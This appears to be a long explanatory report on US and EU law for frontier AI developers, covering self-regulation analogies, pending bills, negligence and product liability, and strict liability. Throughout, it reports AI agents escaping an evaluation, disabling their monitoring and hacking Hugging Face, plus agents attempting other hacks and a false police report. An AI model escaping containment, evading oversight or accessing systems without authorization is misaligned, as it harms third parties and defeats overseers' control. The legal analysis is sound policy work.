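After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades each plant about every two years. The chief executives see each other's grades, though the public does not, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited INPO with real improvements. The title refers to the companies' fear that one more accident anywhere could shut them all down.

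The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-policing body, spent years pressing Philadelphia Electric to improve its Peach Bottom plant, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown that it could close a plant.

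AI developers have a similar reason to police each other, since another attack like the one on Hugging Face could bring stricter laws for all of them. But nuclear companies mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share what they learned without helping a competitor. Anthropic's redactions suggest that AI companies would find sharing lessons much harder.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Firms that trade stocks for the public generally must join, whereas companies chose whether to sign the White House accord. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions.

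FINRA's predecessor shows why that supervision matters. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers quoted almost all prices in quarters of a dollar and avoided odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and their customers paid the difference. The industry's own regulator had failed to stop this, and in 1996 the SEC censured it and ordered reforms. Christie and Schultz noticed the pattern because the prices were public, but most of the evidence about AI models' behavior is not.

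In Boeing's case, by contrast, the regulator had ample power but delegated much of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that Boeing had kept important information about the software from the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did certification work, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

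| Arrangement | Who has to take part | Who can punish a company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | In practice, every nuclear operator | Other operators and insurers, with a federal regulator behind them | A stubborn company can resist its peers |
| FINRA | Stockbrokers who deal with the public | FINRA itself, under the SEC | The industry may tolerate a profitable abuse |
| Boeing's certification | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA | The regulator depends on the company for information |
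| White House accord | Six companies that chose to sign | Nobody | The companies can ignore it |

Self-policing may still be useful. Nuclear operators probably learned more from INPO's inspectors, many of whom had run plants, than they would have from a government checklist. But a public regulator can step in when INPO or FINRA fails. The accord has no regulator behind it and its membership is voluntary, so it is weaker than either, and their example is not proof that it can work alone.

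The Boeing case shows that adding a regulator is not enough either. An agency that cannot test a model itself, or hire people who understand it, may end up approving models on the developer's word. AI regulators are especially at risk because developers can pay the few available experts much more than regulators can.

### A standards body and an order to disclose

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. The White House task force may also let the industry form its own organization. Either could be useful, since auditors have few agreed standards to apply, and engineers from several labs could probably write better ones than Congress. It matters more whether a developer could refuse to join, and whether a public agency could overrule the body when it was too lenient. If developers can leave whenever they dislike a rule, the body can be no stricter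 than its least willing important member will accept. Compulsory membership would require a law, as it did for stockbrokers.

The Trump administration no longer relies on self-policing alone. In October 2026, weeks after Trump said that AI firms should police themselves, the White House ordered them to disclose incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed many of theirs voluntarily, so the order matters most for companies that had not. But without a statute, it would be hard to enforce against those companies.

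### The three federal bills

Congress is considering three main bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

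| Bill | Who tests the models | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets government safety standards and covers models used only internally |

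*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the original, bipartisan version of the bill in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but if Congress had passed a weak one, states could not have made up for it. State laws are currently the only laws in the United States that specifically bind frontier developers. Trahan's revision drops the provision overriding state laws, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

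The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, who include one Republican, published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to oversee AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Developers would also be liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

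These tests would fill a gap in the White House accord, whose auditors answer to the company that hires them. They would also address the problem that no outsider could have required OpenAI to switch on its monitor in July. But a test before internal use might still have come too late to prevent that incident, because the agents escaped during evaluation. The evaluators would need access to the company's own tests as well as the finished model.

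The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on independent testers partly because the government has few of its own. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a required government assessment is only as strong as the agency's capacity to carry it out, so the agency needs enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so the government might be able to test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Boeing's history is a reason to prefer government testers, provided Congress pays for them. A license from an agency that had not really examined the model could be worse than none, because the developer would use it to reassure customers and, after an accident, to defend itself in court.

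Hashim and colleagues favor strong legislation but see a serious problem with the SAFE AI Act. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, developers' main new obligations would begin in July 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared that agents capable of taking over the internet might be 6 to 12 months away. If he is even roughly right, the first developers to train such agents will have to decide how to contain them before most of the law applies.

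## How negligence and product law judge a developer's safeguards

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but anyone in the United States injured by a developer's carelessness can already sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Negligence is a tort, meaning a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the victim can sue. Judges developed negligence law in cases about carriages, barges and machinery, and it applies to new technology by default. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

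### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies because her doctors cannot look up her allergies. To win a negligence case, her family has to prove four things.

The developer must have owed the patient a duty of care. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024), explains that modern courts define this duty very broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so defendants seldom dispute it. The patient need not have been a customer. But a court might find no duty to someone the developer could not have foreseen harming, such as a distant victim of a model it gave away.

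To be liable, the developer must also have breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable developer would have been. Good intentions and inexperience are no excuse. According to Choi, even an unpaid hobbyist must know what any reasonable AI modeler would know, though nobody has to adopt research that is not yet well established.

The breach must have caused the death. If the agent would have escaped even with a monitor running, the missing monitor did not cause the death. The harm must also be of a kind the developer should have foreseen, although the developer need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. Choi thinks a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably responsible even if it could not have predicted the specific harm.

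Finally, someone must have suffered an injury that the law recognizes, usually to their body or property. A driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket, but nobody can sue him for negligence. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, so the patient's family has a much better claim than a company that spent $3 million investigating a break-in that damaged nothing.

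### When a precaution is worth its cost

In 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor and sank while the employee who should have been aboard was absent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that the barge's owner shared the blame and expressed the owner's duty as a formula. If *P* is the probability of an accident, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *B* is the burden of preventing it, the owner is careless to omit the precaution when *B* < *P* × *L*.

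Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the relevant probability is the size of the reduction. Suppose a $5 million containment system would cut the chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 1%. That two-point reduction lowers the expected loss by $10 million, twice what the system costs, so a developer that omits it is careless.

A second system, also costing $5 million, would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. It would reduce expected harm by only $2.5 million, so the developer may leave it out. Together the two systems cost $10 million and save $12.5 million, which makes the pair look worthwhile, but $10 million of that saving comes from the first system. Courts therefore need to judge each precaution separately.

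The loss in Hand's formula includes everyone's losses, not just the developer's, so a precaution can be bad for business and still legally necessary. But the formula is less demanding than the British standard of reasonable practicability. The British standard would probably require a developer to spend $12 million to prevent $10 million of expected harm, which Hand's formula would not.

Nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented escape, and juries rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is most useful when the cost of a precaution and the expected harm differ greatly. For example, the monitor that OpenAI left off in July would probably have cost so little to run that even a low probability of a break-in would have justified using it.

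### When a whole industry is careless

A developer might reply that its competitors did the same. Hand had rejected this defense 15 years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug companies did not supply them. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but he ruled against the tugs, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

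Evidence that a practice is customary still helps a defendant, because the industry may have a good reason for it. AI companies commonly switch off classifiers during hacking tests to see what a model can do, whereas the tug owners only saved the price of the radios. A jury could reasonably excuse OpenAI for not using classifiers but still blame it for having no monitor.

Voluntary standards serve as evidence in a similar way. Choi explains that following a recognized standard is persuasive, though not conclusive, evidence that a developer was careful. If the developer fell short of the standard, the victim can use that as evidence that it was careless. Vague standards help neither side much. The US government's main framework for managing AI risk, for example, lists principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment".

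The White House accord is specific enough to be more useful in court. If five companies hire an external auditor and a sixth does not, someone injured by the sixth company's model could cite the missing audit as evidence that the company was careless. A company's own safety framework can also show which precautions it thought necessary. Courts generally admit internal rules as evidence but do not treat every breach of them as negligence, partly because that would give companies a reason to write weak rules.

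### Defective products and missing warnings

Product liability focuses more on the product than on the care the company took. American courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as a cracked bottle, and the seller is liable for it even if the seller was careful. A design defect makes every copy of the product dangerous. A warning defect is the lack of a warning about a danger that users would not notice.

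To prove a design defect, the victim often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. This test is close to Hand's formula, and Choi observes that most of product liability now depends on reasonableness. Some courts instead consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions is probably doing what its training made likely, so its flaw is more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect. The best evidence that a reasonable alternative existed may be a rival's chatbot. On the child-safety test that Hilbert cites, models' scores varied so widely that the company with the lowest score would struggle to argue that nothing better was possible. It could not rely on a warning label either, because courts generally expect a seller to remove a danger if it reasonably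 can, and a label is not much use to someone in a crisis.

It is still unclear whether a model is legally a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The best-known ruling so far is a federal one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother in Florida sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on the company's app, killed himself. The judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead, and treated the app as a product where they concerned its design. The defendant companies agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death.

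Product liability also leaves out some of the most dangerous situations because it mainly covers goods that a company sells or distributes commercially. The models that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were never on sale. Product liability may not apply to a stolen model, one whose developer gives away its parameters, or one that escapes from an internal test. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks negligence suits frontier AI better.

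### When a user does the harm

A developer may argue that a user's deliberate act broke the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the injury. This argument sometimes works, but it fails if the user's act was one of the dangers that made the developer's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after three burglaries cannot avoid responsibility for a fourth by arguing that the burglar acted deliberately.

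Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers of a system as foreseeable, so a developer will not always escape liability by showing that someone used a malicious prompt. The developer has a stronger argument that someone else broke the chain of causation if that person retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. The argument that the model itself broke the chain is much weaker, because the developer made the model and chose to release it.

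Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes an ongoing case of this kind, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Much should depend on what he wrote, because asking which gun to take to a building reveals far more about a plan than asking when the building is busiest.

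### Ramakrishnan's two proposals

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their money or feelings. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that carelessly releases an AI sales agent, which then defrauds a customer. A human seller who did this would have committed the tort of deceit. But the agent is not a legal person and the developer did not intend the fraud, so the customer may have no claim against anyone.

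He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. This would extend existing law, but it has some precedent. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, because the employee's past behavior should have alerted the bank. A developer has an even closer connection to its agent, since it made the agent rather than just hiring it.

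Ramakrishnan also bases this duty on companies' voluntary pledges to guard against such behavior. Governments may have held back from regulating because of those pledges, so he thinks it would be unfair to let developers deny the duty now. He concedes that this stretches the usual legal rule, because a fraud victim could rarely show that she had relied on a pledge herself. Companies might also respond by promising less, although those that had already signed could not undo what they had said.

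His other proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. Victims need experts to explain what a developer should have done, but many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the labs, own shares in them, or depend on them for access. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by urging a child to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness from that fact alone. Courts already allow this inference in other cases. In 1863, an English court decided that a man hit by a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool did not have to explain how it had happened. A more aggressive version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

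The inference is fair only if careful companies rarely have such accidents. Suppose both groups handle the same number of conversations. If careless developers' models urged someone to commit suicide once in a million conversations, and careful developers' models once in 100 million, 99% of these failures would come from careless developers. But if careful developers' models failed once in two million conversations, a third of the failures would come from developers who did nothing wrong. Nobody knows the real ratio, which is a reason to prefer the milder version of the rule.

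Under that version, a developer can still answer with evidence of its precautions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the parents of a teenager who killed himself, OpenAI replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

Ramakrishnan reports a more basic objection to negligence from the law professor Gabriel Weil. Some dangerous model behavior may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science, and Weil argues that a negligence claim fails if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model despite this danger can itself be careless. He quotes Lord Reid, a British judge who heard the case of a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Reid wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should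 not play there at all.

Ramakrishnan is right that "we could not have prevented it" is a poor excuse for releasing something dangerous. But the woman lost her case because the House of Lords thought the chance of hitting someone was too small. When a developer releases a model for good reasons and it injures someone, negligence law leaves the victim to bear the loss. For that reason, Weil favors liability without fault.

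### Choi's professional standard

Choi favors negligence because it focuses on what people did when they built a system. He thinks product liability can encourage developers to release a model and then disclaim responsibility for what happens to it. But he doubts there is enough agreement about good AI development for a court to decide what is reasonable.

He suggests that courts could judge developers more like doctors, by the customs of their profession. A doctor who follows a respected minority approach is not negligent just because most doctors would have done something else. Under this standard, AI experts would have to explain their customs in court, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable practices.

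Judging AI developers by their industry's customs brings back the problem of the tugs. A handful of companies in a race set the customs of frontier AI, whereas medical customs come from thousands of doctors with long training and licenses to lose. Choi himself says that complying with industry standards is not enough if the whole industry lags behind. Until AI has something like an independent profession, reasonable care is the safer standard.

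### California bars one defense

Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. OpenAI cannot defend itself in California by saying its agents decided on their own to attack Hugging Face.

The section does not make a developer liable for everything its agents do. The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. For example, it can defend itself by showing that it tested the network and had good reason to think it was secure. Choi already considered the autonomy argument weak, so the section may change few verdicts, but it should spare victims the expense of contesting that argument.

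### The lawsuits over rogue agents

Three California lawsuits deal with the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents.

| Who sued in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), September 29 | OpenAI | The state's anti-hacking law, through its Unfair Competition Law | An order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorization |
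| Four advocacy groups, November 12 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | An order halting further development |
| California's attorney general, November 16 | OpenAI | Public nuisance and Unfair Competition Law | An order to change its practices, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |

None of these claims is for ordinary negligence, probably because the attack injured nobody and Hugging Face, which would have the strongest claim, has not joined LASST's suit. Even Hugging Face might struggle to sue for negligence if its losses were mostly the cost of investigating the attack. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that a man who sent unwanted emails through Intel's computers had not committed a trespass, because he had not damaged or disrupted the computers.

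LASST, a nonprofit, must show that it lost money or property, as the Unfair Competition Law requires of private groups that sue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that LASST claims to have diverted staff and money to deal with the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. A harder problem is that the anti-hacking law mainly forbids *knowingly* accessing a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack. LASST cites section 1714.46 to argue that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct. That section stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not obviously attribute their knowledge to OpenAI. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

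The advocacy groups' suit is much broader. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving agents from more than one company, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. A judge might hesitate to impose a halt even if the groups proved every incident, because a narrower order, such as one requiring better containment, might prevent the same harm with much less disruption.

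California's public nuisance case against OpenAI looks the most like negligence. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the right to clean water. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from AI companies' experiments.

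Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to make paint companies help pay for removing lead paint from old houses, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid maker. The possible penalty is also hard to predict. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a penalty of $2,500 per violation. That would come to $200,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control once, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

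These are allegations, and the state's filing does not prove them. OpenAI has confirmed the attack and the missing classifiers. The main disputes are whether it should have foreseen the attack and whether it misled anyone. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a company spokesman who said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other labs had the same problem, that is relevant evidence, but it would not by itself excuse OpenAI, since the tug owners were held liable even though radios were not yet standard on tugs.

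### Safety claims as deception

A state can also sue a developer for misleading people about how safe its product is. In such a case, the state does not have to prove that a particular precaution was worth its cost, or that a model counts as a product. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing was under strict control and constant oversight when it was not.

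Several other states have brought deception cases over ChatGPT. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. According to a summary by EPIC (2026), a privacy group, the state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. Eight more states sued on October 14, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar case from Texas.

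Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states point to the app's age rating of 12+ or 13+ and to an unfulfilled pledge to put more computing power into safety research. They also argue that the company used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

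Deception claims should work best against specific statements. If a company says it monitored every test, a court can check whether it did, but the court may dismiss "trustworthy and reliable" as the sort of thing all sellers say. Deception cases could give legal force to some of companies' voluntary promises. But a company that says nothing about its safeguards is harder to sue for deception, even if its safeguards are worse.

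Private lawsuits test the duty of care more directly. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced negligence cases in October over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group had already filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California, where courts are handling many of them together. If these cases reach juries, they may show what reasonable care requires of a chatbot developer much sooner than the Hugging Face suits will.

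### A call to the police

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province accuses the company of failing to notify the authorities about the shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Private claims over the shooting have grown to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*).

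American law does not usually require people to stop strangers from committing crimes. *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) established an important exception. A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. OpenAI could object that a chatbot is not a therapist and that the company has no comparable relationship with hundreds of millions of users.

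The province's case is strongest if OpenAI's staff knew of a credible threat, since calling the police takes very little effort. A duty to search every conversation for threats would be far more burdensome. With 900 million weekly users, a filter that wrongly flagged one user in 100,000 would produce 9,000 false alarms a week. Each might send police to an innocent person's door unless someone checked it first. The province would also have to prove that the police would have acted on the call and stopped the shooting.

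The Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats probably contain the evidence for either side. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI would not give the chats to the province. A lawsuit may help obtain them, because a court can order a party to hand over relevant records.

### The European Union's new directive

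The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, while American state courts have left that question open. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

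The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule but goes further, because the company then has to disprove the defect.

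Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of personal data. A patient injured by a faulty medical chatbot could therefore claim, but Hugging Face, as a company, could not. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Fault-based claims still depend on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

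A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defense. AI developers will probably rely on it often. But the defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew, so a developer does not qualify for it simply by not testing.

### The incentive not to look

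American law gives companies more reason to remain ignorant of the dangers their products pose. If a developer writes down a danger and someone is later hurt by it, the victim's lawyers can use the document to show that the developer knew. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can therefore discourage developers from investigating risks and disclosing them. He finds this especially worrying for AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

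By Hand's formula, a developer should spend $30 million to fix a flaw that will otherwise do $50 million of damage. If the developer records the flaw and ignores it, the victims might have an 80% chance of winning in court, for an expected cost of $40 million. If it never looks for the flaw, their chance might be only 20%, so not looking would be the company's cheapest option, at an expected cost of $10 million.

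The incentive would change if victims could win without the company's documents. If they had a 70% chance of winning even when the developer had not looked for the flaw, not looking would cost the developer an expected $35 million, more than finding and fixing the flaw. This is another argument for Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The problem is also smaller for flaws that are cheap to fix, because a company that finds and repairs a flaw avoids the lawsuit.

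The 2026 cases show how a company's disclosures can be used against it. California's complaint cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, and Boone notes that the complaint also cites the company's October report that agents had disabled their monitoring. California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents, which might reflect legal caution, a wish to protect trade secrets, or both. Even so, OpenAI published a detailed account of its new safeguards two days after California sued.

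Lawmakers could bar the use of some safety records as evidence and still let courts hold developers liable for the conduct those records describe. American courts already refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. Federal law also bars lawyers in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for safety reports sent to a regulator would let developers admit a danger without giving plaintiffs a document to use against them in court.

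Ramakrishnan also suggests penalties, such as extra damages when a developer that injures someone had failed to look for the danger or hire independent investigators. He doubts any such change would be enough. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks dangerous abilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking their work before anyone gets hurt.

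## Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Strict liability would make a developer pay for the harm its model does even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The idea gained support after the attack on Hugging Face, and by October 2026 the Trump administration preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe. But experts warned that American law might not cover rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

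### Why careful developers might have to pay

*Your AI Breaks It?* argues that negligence cases leave out the most important decision an AI developer makes, which is whether to build and release the model at all. Weil gives the example of a man driving a large SUV who hits someone. A court will consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people.

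Suppose a hacking test is worth $150,000 to a developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $20 million of damage to strangers. The expected loss is $200,000, so society would be better off without the test. If the developer is liable only for carelessness, it will run the test anyway, because it has taken those precautions and will owe nothing. Under strict liability it will cancel the test, because it would have to pay for any damage however careful it had been.

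Ramakrishnan replied that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. A court could accept that, but the jury would have to weigh all the model's benefits against all the harm it might do, which is much harder than deciding whether a monitor was worth its cost. Strict liability leaves that comparison to the developer, which has better information and would be risking its own money.

Strict liability also makes cases easier to prove, because victims do not have to show negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot realistically prove negligence when only the labs know how they designed and trained their models. Victims would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm, which could be difficult if an attacker had used several models.

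Weil also argues that following best practice may not be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make powerful models safe. For example, an engineer might invent a monitor that no company uses and no regulator has heard of, which would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm. Leaving it out would probably not count as negligence, so a developer may see no reason to build it. Under strict liability, building it would save the developer an expected $3 million.

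The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage innovation. LawAI, a legal research institute, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. If a model does more good than harm, its developer should still be able to sell it at a profit.

This reply assumes that developers collect most of the benefits, and they often don't. A model might earn its developer $1 billion, give the public another $10 billion in better medicine, and cause $2 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would lose money by releasing it, although the world would be $9 billion better off. This is a drawback of strict liability, but most useful businesses benefit people who never pay them, and a demolition company still has to pay for the windows it breaks. A government that wants the better medicine could subsidize it without making the victims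 bear the cost.

### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

Courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

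Weil thinks courts should apply this rule to frontier AI. Porcaro (2026) agrees in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, arguing that nobody can fully remove the risk advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure.

*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows why judges might hesitate to impose strict liability. A tank car had leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago, and Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped it strictly liable. Careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so he thought negligence law was enough.

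The Hugging Face attack is a weaker argument for strict liability than escapes that happen with every known safeguard running. If the monitor that OpenAI left off would have stopped the attack, the problem was carelessness, which negligence law already covers.

The other condition, that the activity is uncommon, is just as uncertain. Very few companies train frontier models, which suggests that it is met. But few companies supply gas or electricity either, and courts have often treated that as common use because pipes and wires are everywhere. A judge could likewise treat developing frontier models as common because chatbots are widely used.

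A break-in that only copies private data does no physical harm. Legislators who want strict liability for AI will probably have to write it into law, since courts may take years to reach it and may disagree.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. A developer would be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

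- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. A hundred separate suicides could therefore qualify if plaintiffs proved that the developer's chatbots caused them.

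Like California's law, the bill would bar developers from blaming a model's autonomy. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that company could then recover part of it from the others. Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would not be liable under the bill, though victims could still sue them for negligence.

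The bill handles computing power better than SB 53 does. It applies only to companies that have carried out at least one training run above a threshold, provisionally 10^26 operations. Such a company is liable for any of its general-purpose models capable of causing a catastrophe, including models trained below the threshold. The institute's summary describes the bill more narrowly than the text does, as covering only models trained above the threshold. Under either version, the bill does not cover a company that has never crossed the threshold.

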